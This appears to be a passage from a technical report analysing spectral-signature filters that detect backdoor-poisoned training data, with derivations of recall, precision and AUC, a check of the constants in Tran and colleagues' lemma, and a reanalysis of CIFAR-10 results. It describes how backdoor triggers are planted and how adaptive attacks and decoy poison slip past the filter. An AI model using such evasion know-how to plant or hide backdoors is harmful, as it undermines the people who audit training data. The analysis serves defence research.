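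Jung (2017), in *Adjusting systematic bias in high dimensional principal component scores*, studied a different limit, in which n stays fixed while the dimension and the spike grow together. With one spike, training projections are longer than the projections on the true direction by a factor ρ, and projections of new points are shorter by the same factor. In the notation used here, ρ² = 1 + γ/ℓ, so the two results agree. Jung also showed that a standard classifier trained on the unadjusted projections of 100 points, from three groups in 5,000 dimensions, did much worse on new points than one trained and tested on rescaled projections.

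Jung's simulations also show that the correction can be unreliable for weak components. For 50 points from the three-group mixture in 5,000 dimensions, the theoretical ρ for the first component was 2.06 and the best-fitting value was 2.22. For the weaker second component, the theoretical value was 2.62 and the best-fitting value was 5.44. In a separate simulation, a third component contained only noise. The variance of its projections was about 121 for the training points and 1.4 for fresh points, and neither set of projections had any noticeable correlation with the true values. Widely spread scores on the training points are therefore not evidence that the eigenvector reflects real structure. Projecting held-out points onto it is a better test.

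### The chance that a poisoned point outranks a clean one

A common summary of a ranking is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the fraction of clean points removed as the cut-off moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random poisoned point ranks above a random clean one. For signed projections the difference between two such points is normal with mean g and variance 2, so

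AUC = Φ(g/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A gap of zero gives 0.5, the value for random guessing, and a gap of 3.37 gives 0.991.

This is the one-sided AUC, for a defender who knows which side the poison is on. The squared outlier score ranks the points less well, because of clean points on the opposite side. Measured from the overall mean, let A be the projection of a poisoned point, with mean (1 − ε)g, and B that of a clean point, with mean −εg. A² exceeds B² exactly when A − B and A + B have the same sign. These two are independent, because A and B are independent and have equal variances, and their means are g and (1 − 2ε)g. Writing P₁ for Φ(g/√2) and P₂ for Φ((1 − 2ε)g/√2),

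AUC of the outlier score = P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂).

For 5% poison and a gap of 3.37, the AUC is 0.976 for the outlier score, compared with 0.991 for the signed projection. This difference matters because most points are clean. Among 950 clean points, an average of 8 rank above a given poisoned point by signed projection, and 23 by outlier score. If half of the points are poisoned, the two groups are equally far from the mean, so P₂ and the outlier score's AUC are both one half, however large the gap.

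The table continues the earlier one for γ = 0.1 and 5% poison.

| Spike strength ℓ | Separation s | q | Score gap g | One-sided AUC | AUC of the outlier score | Stretching factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1.29 |
| 0.40 | 2.9 | 0.30 | 1.59 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 2.29 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 1.00 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 4.15 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 1.10 |
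| 1.19 | 5.0 | 0.86 | 4.63 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.08 |
| 2.00 | 6.5 | 0.93 | 6.25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.05 |

The separation less than doubles from the first row to the fifth, but the gap grows more than fourfold because q also rises.

### Why the overlap alone does not fix the accuracy

In the table, q and the AUC rise together only because γ and ε are fixed. With 100 points in a million dimensions (γ = 10,000), half of them poisoned, and a spike strength of 500, the separation is 44.7. The squared overlap q is only 0.046, which puts the eigenvector 78 degrees from Δ, but g is 9.6, so splitting the points by the sign of their projection would mislabel fewer than one in a million. With five million points in 500 dimensions, 5% of them poisoned, and a separation of 1, q is 0.95 and the eigenvector is closely aligned with Δ. But g is only 0.98 and the one-sided AUC is 0.76, because the groups are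 so close together that even the exact direction could not separate them.

The gap g also depends on the poisoned share ε. Substituting for s gives g² = ℓq/(ε(1 − ε)), so two data sets with the same γ and the same top eigenvalue can have very different gaps. At γ = 0.5 and a spike strength of 1.19, g is 3.37 if the spike comes from 5% poison and 7.4 if it comes from 1% poison lying farther away. A defender can estimate ℓ and q from the eigenvalues, but needs at least a rough idea of ε to predict accuracy from them.

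The same margin above the BBP threshold can also give different accuracies. With 5% poison and a spike 1.5 times as strong as the threshold, g is 0.7 at γ = 0.001, 2.1 at γ = 0.1 and 4.8 at γ = 100. In high dimensions, the poisoned points must lie very far from the clean ones before the eigenvector aligns with their direction at all. At that distance, even a small fraction of the separation is enough to tell the two groups apart.

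Simulations by Lee and colleagues show the same contrast. At γ = 500, with a spike about four times the threshold, the cosine between the sample and true eigenvectors was 0.38, but the training points' projections on the two eigenvectors had a correlation of about 0.96, close to the theoretical value of 0.97. Lee and colleagues prove that the square of this correlation tends to 1 − γ/ℓ². Multiplying this limit by ℓ/(1 + ℓ), the share of the variance along Δ that comes from the labels, recovers p.

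The factor 1 − γ/ℓ² in the formula for q also shows how much the squared overlap falls because the defender doesn't know the labels. If the defender had all the labels, the natural estimate of Δ would be the difference between the two group averages. The noise in that estimate has variance 1/(nε(1 − ε)) in each of the d dimensions, so the estimate's squared overlap with Δ would be 1/(1 + γ/ℓ), which is below 1 because there are too few points to average out the noise. Multiplying this value by 1 − γ/ℓ² gives q. In the million-dimensional example the two factors are 0.048 and 0.96, so the direction would be almost as poor with labels as without. For the 1,000 points in 500 dimensions they are 0.70 and 0.65, and the labels would raise g from 3.37 to 4.19.

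### When sorting is possible and the direction is not

Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, turned this difference into a general theorem. The standard tool for such questions, a theorem that Wedin published in 1972, gives a single error bound for the left and right singular vectors together, which has to be loose enough for the worse of the two. Cai and Zhang bound them separately. In the notation used here, and up to constant factors,

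1 − q is at most γ(1 + ℓ)/ℓ², and 1 − p is at most (ℓ + γ)/ℓ².

These bounds behave like the exact limits, but they don't require d and n to grow in proportion, and they hold for a broad class of non-Gaussian noise. Cai and Zhang also prove that no estimator can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

When γ is large, estimating the direction accurately requires ℓ to be much larger than γ, while labelling the points accurately only requires ℓ to be much larger than √γ. The million-dimensional example lies between the two, with ℓ = 500, √γ = 100 and γ = 10,000. One reason is that sorting the points involves n unknown labels, whereas estimating Δ involves d unknown coordinates. In *An ℓp theory of PCA and spectral clustering*, Abbe, Fan and Wang (2022) add the geometric reason that, in high dimensions, many directions separate the groups and most of them are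 not close to Δ.

Cai and Zhang proved a lower bound for clustering two groups centred at μ and −μ, with at least as many dimensions as points. If the length of μ is below a constant times γ^(1/4), every method mislabels at least a quarter of the points on average for some choice of μ. In this model ℓ is the squared length of μ, so the condition is that ℓ is below a constant times √γ, which is the BBP threshold apart from the constant. A defender who knows nothing about Δ therefore can't filter accurately far below the threshold by replacing the top eigenvector with a better method, although knowing that Δ has only a few large entries does help.

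### How fast the error falls

Spectral clustering, which is closely related to the filter, projects the points onto the leading eigenvectors and then splits them into groups. In the two-group model with equal groups, splitting at the midpoint mislabels a fraction Φ(−g/2) of the points, which shrinks roughly like e^(−g²/8) when the gap g is large.

Abbe and colleagues prove a matching result for the model with centres μ and −μ, with no restriction on how the dimension grows. Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) equals ℓ²/(ℓ + γ) in the present notation, and the expected error is at most about e^(−SNR/2) as SNR grows. For equal groups, g²/4 is smaller than SNR by γ/(ℓ + γ), which is less than 1, so the two exponents agree to leading order. Once SNR exceeds 2 log n by any fixed factor, the method labels every point correctly with probability tending to 1. Cai and Zhang had earlier proved only that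 the error is at most of order 1/SNR.

The improvement comes from studying individual entries of the singular vector. A bound on the vector's average error still allows the error to be concentrated on a few points, where it could flip their labels. Abbe and colleagues show that, for all but a tiny fraction of points, the entry is close to the projection of the point onto the average of all the other points, each multiplied by its true label of +1 or −1. A supervised classifier with access to the other labels would use this same projection. For strong signals, therefore, missing labels hardly affect the error rate, which is consistent with the factor 1 − γ/ℓ² approaching 1.

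Their method differs from the usual filter in that it sets to zero the diagonal of the n × n matrix of inner products between points, which contains the points' squared lengths. In round noise the lengths are nearly equal, so this changes little. If some points are much noisier than others, their large diagonal entries can pull the singular vector towards those points, and zeroing the diagonal prevents this.

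Löffler and colleagues treat any fixed number of groups and keep the diagonal. They prove that the error is at most about e^(−s²/8) for large s, where s is the smallest distance between two centres. Others had already proved that no method can achieve a better exponent. This exponent is the one for g = s, as if the direction were known exactly. Their theorem requires γ to be small compared with s, which makes the loss from misalignment too small to affect the leading term. They advise caution in much higher dimensions, where the leading singular values become almost equal and are of little use for identifying which directions carry signal.

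These theorems measure error as the fraction of all points mislabelled, which, like accuracy, is not very informative when the poison is rare. In the example with 1,000 points and a gap of 3.37, splitting at the midpoint between the two means would mislabel 4.6% of points, hardly better than the 5% from calling everything clean. The one-sided AUC is 0.991, so the ranking is good, but the midpoint is the wrong threshold when clean points outnumber poisoned ones by 19 to 1. The exponents are also only asymptotic. At this gap, e^(−g²/8) is 0.24, about five times the actual error.

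### Noise that is not round

The rotation argument requires spherical Gaussian noise. Löffler and colleagues note that their proof of the exact exponent fails without it, although a weaker guarantee, with an error of order (1 + γ)/s², still holds. The leave-one-out argument can also work for non-Gaussian noise. If a point has independent coordinates and v₋ spreads its weight over many of them, the point's projection is a sum of many small terms and will be close to normal. The shrinkage theorem of Lee and colleagues assumes only independent underlying variables with a finite fourth moment.

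If the two groups have different spreads along v, the gap between their means can no longer be expressed as a multiple of a single noise level. For normal projections with standard deviations τ₁ and τ₂ and means a distance m apart, the one-sided AUC is Φ(m/√(τ₁² + τ₂²)). Kawamoto, Goto and Tsukuda (2023), in *Spectral clustering algorithm for the allometric extension model*, analyse groups with unequal covariances whose longest axes both run along the line between the centres. They bound the probability of mislabelling a training point by a normal tail that depends on the larger of the two spreads, plus a term that vanishes as the dimension grows. Their guarantee of perfect labelling requires many more points than dimensions and a squared separation that grows at least in proportion to the dimension.

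*On the Consistency of Spectral Clustering under Generalized Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) moves further from the Gaussian case. It passes each coordinate of a Gaussian mixture through an unknown increasing or decreasing function and shows that, under certain conditions, spectral clustering still recovers the groups, even when the resulting data look far from Gaussian. This is mildly encouraging for the filter, because many neural representations have gone through a function of roughly this kind. But consistency only means that the error tends to zero, so the result doesn't give the value of g needed to predict how many poisoned points a filter will miss.

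## 2018: the spectral-signature filter and the rule of removing 1.5ε

The score gap g determines how good the ranking is, but a filter also needs a cut-off. The first such filters set the cut-off by comparing the scores with what clean data could produce, and the practice of removing a fixed number of points came later.

### Cutting where the tail is too heavy

These filters come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong or malicious. The original task was to estimate a mean in many dimensions. If σ is 1, clean points lie about √d from their mean. An adversary can therefore place a fraction ε of the points at that same distance, all in one direction, and shift the sample mean by about ε√d without making any planted point unusually distant.

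In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) built a filter on the observation that if a few points move the mean a long way, many of them must lie far out in a common direction, which the top eigenvector can reveal. If any direction has too much variance, the filter removes points far out along this eigenvector. Otherwise, it accepts the sample mean. The resulting error doesn't grow with the dimension.

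Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, refined the analysis and made the filter usable. For clean Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, let λ be the extra variance along the top eigenvector. If λ is below a constant times ε log(1/ε), the filter stops. Otherwise it looks for a distance T such that the share of points farther than T + 3√(ελ) from the mean exceeds

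8e^(−T²/2) + a small correction,

and removes all points beyond that distance. Then it starts again with the remaining points. The term 3√(ελ) allows for the shift that the poison has already caused in the mean. Clean points can supply only about 2e^(−T²/2) of the total, plus a similar correction, so at least about three-quarters of the removed points must be poisoned. The tail rule sets a minimum precision and leaves the number of removals open.

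If the true direction is known in the basic model with 5% poison at a separation of 5, the smallest cut-off that satisfies this rule is about 4σ from the mean. It removes about three-quarters of the poison and almost no clean points.

If the defender knows only an upper bound on the variance of the clean data, there is no bell curve to compare the tail with, so the 2017 filter draws its cut-off at random. The draw makes each point's chance of removal proportional to its outlier score. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that this removes, on average, at least twice as many poisoned points as clean ones while the top eigenvalue stays above nine times the variance bound.

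Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, worked independently on the same problem and did not rely on the top eigenvector alone. Their method removes or down-weights distant points, keeps the top half of the principal components, and repeats this within that half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. Keeping many directions helps because an adversary can use decoys to pull the top eigenvector away from most of the poison. The adversary places a tenth of the poison far out on both sides of the mean along one line, and puts the rest at a single point in a perpendicular direction.

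In a hypothetical dataset of 2,000 points in 500 dimensions, 100 points are poisoned, and ten of those are decoys. The decoys lie √500σ, or about 22σ, from the centre, no farther than ordinary clean points, but they add 2.5σ² to the variance along their line. The other 90 poisoned points, at a separation of 5σ, add only 1.07σ² along theirs, so the top eigenvector aligns with the decoys. A filter that removes 150 points in one pass would delete the ten decoys and 140 clean points but miss the other 90. A filter that recomputes the eigenvector after removing the decoys has a chance of finding the rest.

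### From a tail rule to a fixed count

The theoretical tail rule was too cautious in practice. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation often removed no outliers, so they adjusted a constant in the tail bound by trial and error until the filter removed roughly a fraction ε of the points, accepting any result between ε/2 and 3ε/2. The cut-off therefore already depended on an assumed fraction of poisoned points.

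Their synthetic tests of mean estimation were easy in one respect. With 1,000 points per dimension, γ was 0.001 and the BBP threshold only 0.03, so at 10% poison almost any noticeable shift would align the eigenvector with it. Their real data were genetic measurements of 1,387 Europeans, whose two leading components roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Added noise points destroyed the map. The filter largely restored it but also removed some real people, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four people in the sample, and a small genuine group can raise the variance just as a small poisoned one can.

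*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to gradients instead of data points. An example's gradient measures how the model's error on that example changes with each parameter. Sever trains a model, computes outlier scores from the gradients, removes the examples with high scores and trains again. The guarantee uses the random cut-off, but the experiments removed a fixed fraction in each round. For regression this was ε/2 in each of four rounds, or about 2ε in total. For spam classification, two rounds together removed just enough points from the smaller class to eliminate all the outliers if they were all in that class.

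With outliers equal to 3% of the clean spam data, six of 48 attacks still pushed the test error well above 7% after two rounds of filtering, in the worst case to 13.5%. The model at first classified some of the outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them until others had been removed. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

### The algorithm of Tran, Li and Mądry

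Jerry Li, who co-authored Sever and both earlier papers by Diakonikolas and colleagues, also worked on the spectral-signature filter. Tran and colleagues applied the same score to a network's representations, one label at a time. Their algorithm takes an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many examples from each label, and retrains the network from a random initialization.

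The 2018 filter omits two safeguards that the 2016 and 2017 filters had. It computes the eigenvector only once, so it cannot try again if that eigenvector is a decoy. It also never checks whether the top eigenvalue is suspiciously large, so it removes as many examples from a clean label as from a poisoned one. With a bound of 500 and the ten labels of CIFAR-10, the algorithm as written deletes 7,500 of 50,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. These deletions apparently do little harm. In the reported runs, retrained networks had an accuracy of about 92% to 93% on ordinary test images, the same as a network trained on clean data.

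Tran and colleagues give no reason for the factor 1.5. The closest precedent is the upper end of the range from ε/2 to 3ε/2 in the 2017 filter, but they don't mention a connection. Sever uses different budgets, ε and 2ε. No one questioned the factor in the four published conference reviews of Tran and colleagues' paper. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) adopted it for their own defence in *SPECTRE*, "following the same choice". One practical argument for some margin is that a defender may underestimate the amount of poison. Removing 1.5 times the assumed number can still catch everything if the true number is up to 50% higher.

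### Spectral separability

The theory in the 2018 paper concerns a different question, namely when a good cut-off exists. Let v be the top eigenvector of the true covariance of the mixture. Tran and colleagues call the clean and poisoned distributions ε-spectrally separable if there is a distance t such that

- fewer than a share ε of clean points lie farther than t from the overall mean along v, and
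- fewer than a share ε of poisoned points lie closer than t.

Their main lemma states that this holds whenever neither group has variance above σ² in any direction and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

In this report's notation, that means a separation s of at least √(6/ε) and a spike strength ℓ of at least 6(1 − ε). With 5% poison, s must be at least 11 and ℓ at least 5.7.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that v captures enough of Δ. Let m be the distance between the two group means along v. The mixture's variance along Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², and its variance along v can't be smaller, because v is the top eigenvector. But along v, each group has variance at most σ², so the total is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)m². Combining the two gives

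m² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

Dividing by ‖Δ‖² gives a bound on the squared overlap, q ≥ 1 − 1/ℓ, which holds for groups of any shape. Under the lemma's condition, q is at least 2/3, so m² is at least 4σ²/ε.

The second step finds the cut-off. Chebyshev's inequality says that in any distribution with variance σ², at most a share σ²/a² lies farther than a from the mean. Setting a = σ/√ε makes this share ε. Along v, the clean mean lies εm from the overall mean, so a cut-off of t = εm + σ/√ε leaves at most a share ε of the clean points outside. The poisoned mean lies (1 − ε)m away on the other side. At most a share ε of the poisoned points falls inside the cut-off if (1 − ε)m is at least t + σ/√ε, or equivalently if

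(1 − 2ε)m ≥ 2σ/√ε.

### Checking the constants

The printed proof contains two slips. One is in the result of the first step, which Tran and colleagues state as m² ≥ 2σ²/ε, although their own calculation gives 4σ²/ε. The second step needs the 4 to show that fewer than ε of the poisoned points fall inside the cut-off, because a 2 would give the weaker bound of 5.8ε.

The second slip is the omission of the factor 1 − 2ε in the last inequality. If C is the constant in the lemma's condition ‖Δ‖² ≥ Cσ²/ε, the corrected argument needs

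C ≥ 4/(1 − 2ε)² + 1/(1 − ε).

The published value of 6 satisfies this only up to a poisoned share of about 5%. The constant would have to be 7.4 at 10% and 12.4 at 20%, though a sharper argument might still justify 6 for larger shares. Tran and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants, and neither slip changes the basic result that the groups are separable when they are far enough apart.

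### How the lemma compares with the BBP threshold

The table compares several conditions for 5% poison. The first two rows also assume round noise and γ = 0.1.

| Condition | Minimum spike strength ℓ | Minimum separation s |
|---|---|---|
| BBP threshold: the top eigenvector starts to follow Δ | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| The groups are ε-separable along the sample eigenvector, with normal scores | 0.89 | 4.3 |
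| Lemma of Tran and colleagues, true covariance | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Their finite-sample version | 9.5 | 14.1 |

Much of the difference between the second and third rows comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which has to cover the worst possible distribution. At 5% poison, it requires the two projected means to be about 10 standard deviations apart, compared with only 3.8 if the scores are normally distributed.

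The lemma also allows any clean covariance up to σ²I. The clean points may vary very little along Δ but have variance σ² in another direction, so the bound q ≥ 1 − 1/ℓ guarantees nothing until ℓ exceeds 1. The BBP formula can give a stronger guarantee because it assumes the clean noise has the same variance in every direction.

However, the lemma is too optimistic because it concerns the true covariance and so leaves out γ. With more than about 32 dimensions per point, √γ exceeds 5.7, and the lemma's condition can hold at 5% poison while the spike is still below the BBP threshold. The finite-sample version avoids this by requiring at least on the order of d·log n/ε points.

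Real image data fall far short of that requirement. Hayase and colleagues ran similar experiments on the same kind of network and report 4,096-dimensional representations. With 250 poisoned images added, the target label has only 5,250 images, while d·log n/ε is more than 700,000. The aspect ratio γ is 0.78, and under isotropic noise the BBP threshold corresponds to a separation of 4.4. With 500 poisoned images, that separation falls to 3.2.

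### Why separability does not lead to 1.5

Tran and colleagues write that if the groups are ε-separable, removing the top ε share of points essentially guarantees the removal of all the poison. The definition is weaker than that. It allows almost a share ε of the clean points to lie beyond the cut-off together with all the poisoned ones, so the points beyond it can make up as much as

ε(1 − ε) + ε = 2ε − ε²

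of the data. With 1,000 points and 50 poisons, that is about 97 points, of which 47 are clean.

The definition also doesn't specify the order of the points beyond the cut-off. In the worst case, the 47 clean points all have higher scores than any poisoned point. Removing 50 points would then catch only three poisoned points, and removing 75 would catch 28. To be sure of removing everything beyond the cut-off, the defender needs a factor of 2 − ε, or 1.95 in this example. So the lemma doesn't show that a factor of 1 or 1.5 is safe. The filter does much better than this worst case when the scores form two overlapping bell curves, and predicting its precision and recall requires the score distributions.

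### The two conventions for ε

The symbol ε has three meanings in the 2018 paper. In the lemma, it is the poisoned share of all points, as it is here. In the algorithm, it is a number of images. In the results tables, it is the number of poisoned images as a percentage of the clean images with the target label. Hayase and colleagues explicitly use this last definition, and Diakonikolas and colleagues also count the outliers in Sever as a percentage of the clean data. In their 2017 genetic experiment, however, Diakonikolas and colleagues added ε/(1 − ε) noise points per real person, so noise made up a share ε of the final data.

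If r is the number of poisoned points per clean point, the poisoned share of the whole training set is ε = r/(1 + r). A reported r of 5% therefore gives ε = 4.8%, and 10% gives 9.1%. The difference is small, but someone who multiplies the reported 10% by all 5,500 images and then by 1.5 would remove 825 images instead of the intended 750.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to one label. The trigger was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, with a chosen position and colour. They picked four of the eight pairs of source and target classes by hand and the other four at random.

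"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" applied the filter to representations from the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the end of the network, because on average it removed the most poison there. A defender can't choose the layer this way without already knowing which images are poisoned, so the reported results may be slightly better than a defender would get.

The next table shows two of the attacks, planes labelled as birds and cars labelled as cats, after a single pass of the filter.

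| Target label | Poisoned images | Share ε | Images removed | Poison left | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 4.8% | 375 | 57 | 77% | 51% |
| Bird | 500 | 9.1% | 750 | 7 | 99% | 66% |
| Cat | 250 | 4.8% | 375 | 24 | 90% | 60% |
| Cat | 500 | 9.1% | 750 | 0 | 100% | 67% |

A filter that removes 1.5 times the true number of poisons can't have a precision above two-thirds, so the last row is the best possible result. Doubling the number of poisoned images made the filter more accurate in both attacks. The 57 poisoned planes that the filter missed did little harm. After retraining, the network classified 2.0% of planes with the trigger as birds, down from 74.2%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the poison.

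These were the two hardest cases. Tran and colleagues tested 18 backdoors on the ResNet. With 250 poisoned images, the filter removed all of them in nine cases. With 500, it removed all of them in 11 cases and never left more than seven poisoned images.

In six of the 18 runs with 250 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on fewer than 90% of the triggered test images before filtering. The filter left 57, 24, 14, 10, 7 and 1 poisoned images in those runs, and never more than one in the other 12. A likely explanation is that a network that relies more on the trigger also puts the poisoned images farther from the clean ones. If so, the filter misses the most poison when the backdoor is weakest, which would be fortunate for a defender.

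Two reviewers of Tran and colleagues' paper worried about classes that contain several natural groups, since the filter looks for differences between group means. The published paper includes a test in which cats and dogs share the label "pets". When pets were the target, the filter removed all the poison in all eight runs. When pets were the source of the poison and automobiles the target, it left at most six poisoned images. One reviewer still found the evidence insufficient after the rebuttal, because the tests didn't cover strongly divided classes or an attacker who tries to evade the filter.

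### Estimating the separation from the published measurements

Tran and colleagues don't report s, but their measurements allow a rough estimate. Adding the poison moved the mean representation by 6.19 for birds and 7.34 for cats. This shift equals ε‖Δ‖, so dividing it by ε gives ‖Δ‖. The measurements accompany a plot with 500 poisoned images, which suggests that ε is 1/11. If so, ‖Δ‖ is 68 for birds and 81 for cats.

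The noise can be calculated from the singular values, because the square of a singular value of the centred data matrix, divided by the number of points, is the variance along the corresponding singular vector. For the poisoned birds, the top singular value of 1,613 gives a variance of 473. If the top eigenvector is aligned with Δ, the distance between the groups accounts for ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², or 384, and the remaining 90 is variance within the groups. Then σ is about 9.5 along Δ, and s is about 7.2. The same calculation for the cats gives an s of 7.8.

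The estimate of 7 to 8 assumes 500 poisoned images and an aligned eigenvector. The first assumption is fairly safe. With only 250 poisoned images, the poison alone would have added a variance of 767 along Δ for the birds, but the top singular value would then imply a variance of only 496 in the widest direction. The estimate also treats the paper's numbers as singular values of the centred representations, as the main text describes them. The table's caption attributes them to the covariance matrix, which would make them variances. In that case, with 500 poisoned images, s would be only about 2, too small to explain how the filter found nearly all of them.

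The second assumption is harder to check, but the measurements limit how wrong it can be. Clean birds have a variance of 285 in the direction where they vary most. If neither group's variance along the top eigenvector exceeds 285, q must be at least 0.49 and the score gap at least 2.8. For cats, the same reasoning gives a q of at least 0.81 and a gap of at least 5.1.

The lemma doesn't cover these experiments. At a poisoned share of 1/11, it requires ‖Δ‖²/σ² to be at least 66, where σ² is at least the variance in the widest clean direction. The measured ratio is at most 16 for birds and 32 for cats, yet the filter removed at least 98% of the poison in both cases.

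The widest clean direction may also explain why 57 planes remained when only 250 were added. If Δ and the noise had stayed the same, halving the number of planes would have lowered the variance along Δ to about 300, barely above the 285 in the widest clean direction. For the cats, the margin is much larger, about 400 against 207. Δ was probably also smaller, since the backdoor worked on only 74% of the triggered planes, compared with 90% when there were 500. When two directions have nearly equal variance, the top eigenvector can mix them, and some of each image's outlier score then comes from ordinary differences between birds.

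## What the overlap predicts for precision and recall under the 1.5ε rule

The 1.5ε rule fixes the number of removals in advance, which limits precision and recall whatever score the filter uses to rank the points.

### Limits set by the number of removals

Suppose n points carry the poisoned label. Then εn of them are poisoned, and the filter removes 1.5εn. If its recall is R, then Rεn of the removed points are poisoned, so

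precision = Rεn/(1.5εn) = R/1.5.

When a filter removes the top 1.5ε of the points, its precision equals its recall divided by 1.5, so precision can't exceed two-thirds. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020), for example, reports recall under this rule, and precision can be calculated from it.

The ceiling on precision is much lower for a defender who doesn't know which label the attacker chose. With ten labels of equal size, the rule removes 1.5εn points from each, or 15εn in total, and at most εn of these are poisoned. Precision is therefore at most 1/15, or about 6.7%.

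*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) tests the spectral filter as a baseline for a different defence. On CIFAR-10, the filter caught every poisoned image from a BadNets attack and removed 4.2% of the clean images. Against an adaptive attack designed to keep poisoned and clean representations close together, it caught 1.1% of the poisoned images and removed 4.5% of the clean ones. Both false-positive rates follow from the number of images the rule removes. If 150 of the 50,000 training images are poisoned, the rule removes 225 images from each label, or 2,250 in all. Of these, 2,100 are clean if recall is perfect, and about 2,248 are clean if recall is 1.1%. The false-positive rate therefore barely changes when the filter fails, while precision falls from 6.7% to less than 0.1%.

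These removals can lower accuracy. In the same tests, the filter removed 15% of an entirely clean training set, and the retrained network's accuracy was 91.3% instead of 94.1%. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, accuracy hardly changed.

Spreading the removals over several labels can also cap recall. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested the squared score on chest X-rays with two labels. In one run, 235 of the 4,708 training images were poisoned, all among the 1,449 images with the target label. Tamang flagged the top-ranked 5% of images within each label, 235 in total. Only about 72 of these had the target label, and the rest had the label with no poison, so recall could not exceed about 31%. The ranking was excellent, since the reported recall of 31.1% means that practically every flagged image with the target label was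 poisoned.

Underestimating ε can also cap recall. A defender who assumes half the true share removes only 0.75εn points, so recall can't exceed 75% even with a perfect ranking.

### Recall as a normal tail area

How close a filter comes to these ceilings depends on the score gap g. In units of the projected noise, the poisoned and clean projections are centred at (1 − ε)g and −εg, as before. The filter removes every point whose projection lies farther than some cut-off t from zero on either side. Hence

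recall = Φ((1 − ε)g − t) + Φ(−(1 − ε)g − t),

false-positive rate = Φ(εg − t) + Φ(−εg − t).

In each line, one term is the tail on the group's own side of the mean and the other is the tail on the opposite side. The 1.5ε rule determines t through the condition

ε × recall + (1 − ε) × false-positive rate = 1.5ε.

No closed formula gives t, but the left side falls steadily as t grows, so a few trial values are enough to find it.

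In this example, 5% of 5,000 points in 500 dimensions (γ = 0.1) are poisoned, at a separation of 4. The spike strength ℓ is 0.0475 × 16, or 0.76. The overlap formula gives a q of 0.73, so g is 4 × √0.73, or 3.42. The poisoned projections are centred at 3.25 and the clean ones at −0.17. The 1.5ε rule removes 7.5% of the points, which puts the cut-off on the absolute projection at 2.16. Recall is Φ(3.25 − 2.16) = Φ(1.09), or 86%, since the poison's other tail is negligible. The false-positive rate is 3.4%. The filter therefore removes 375 points, made up of 216 of the 250 poisoned points and 159 of the 4,750 clean ones, for a precision of 58%.

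The table repeats the calculation for other separations, with one change in each of the last two columns. "True direction" uses Δ instead of the sample eigenvector, and "One-sided" removes points only from the poisoned side.

| Separation s | q | Score gap g | Recall | Precision | Recall, true direction | Recall, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5% | 5% | 64% | 7.5% |
| 2.75 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 23% | 15% | 71% | 35% |
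| 3 | 0.37 | 1.82 | 43% | 28% | 77% | 57% |
| 3.5 | 0.60 | 2.71 | 70% | 47% | 88% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 3.42 | 86% | 58% | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.63 | 98% | 66% | 99% | >99% |
| 6 | 0.91 | 5.73 | >99% | 67% | >99% | >99% |

When the separation doubles from 2.5 to 5, the filter improves from chance level to nearly perfect. The second row is less reliable than the others because its spike strength of 0.36 is at the edge of the blurred zone around the BBP threshold.

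With fewer points, the filter does worse at the same separation. In the earlier example of 1,000 points in 500 dimensions at a separation of 5, g is 3.37 and the filter catches about 43 of the 50 poisoned points (85%).

We can also solve the equations for g when recall is known. The number of poisoned planes that Tran and colleagues missed implies a gap of about 3.0 when there were 250 planes and 4.7 when there were 500. For the 250 poisoned cars among the cats, the gap is about 3.7. The gap of 4.7 is smaller than the separation of about 7 estimated from the singular values of the same bird data. With a gap of 7 and normal scores, the filter would have caught all 500 planes. Either the eigenvector was not fully aligned with Δ, or some planes lay much closer to the birds than a normal distribution predicts, and the counts alone can't show which.

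### Wrong direction or overlapping groups

A filter can miss poisoned points because they overlap with the clean points even along the true direction, which separates them best, or because the eigenvector points away from that direction. Comparing the filter's recall with the recall along the true direction shows how much is lost to each cause.

At a separation of 3, the filter misses 57% of the poison. A defender who knew Δ would still miss 23%, so overlap between the groups causes 23 percentage points of the loss and the misaligned eigenvector causes the other 35 (the figures are rounded). At a separation of 4, overlap causes 6 points and misalignment 8. At 2.5, just below the threshold, overlap causes 36 points and misalignment 57. The groups are still far enough apart there for a useful filter, but the top eigenvector gives no information about the direction of Δ.

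Only the loss from misalignment shrinks with more data. At a separation of 4, with the poisoned share unchanged, increasing the dataset from 5,000 to 50,000 points would raise recall from 86% to nearly 94%, and adding more would not improve it noticeably. To reduce the loss from overlap, the defender needs a representation in which the poison lies farther from the clean points relative to the noise.

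### Rarer poison

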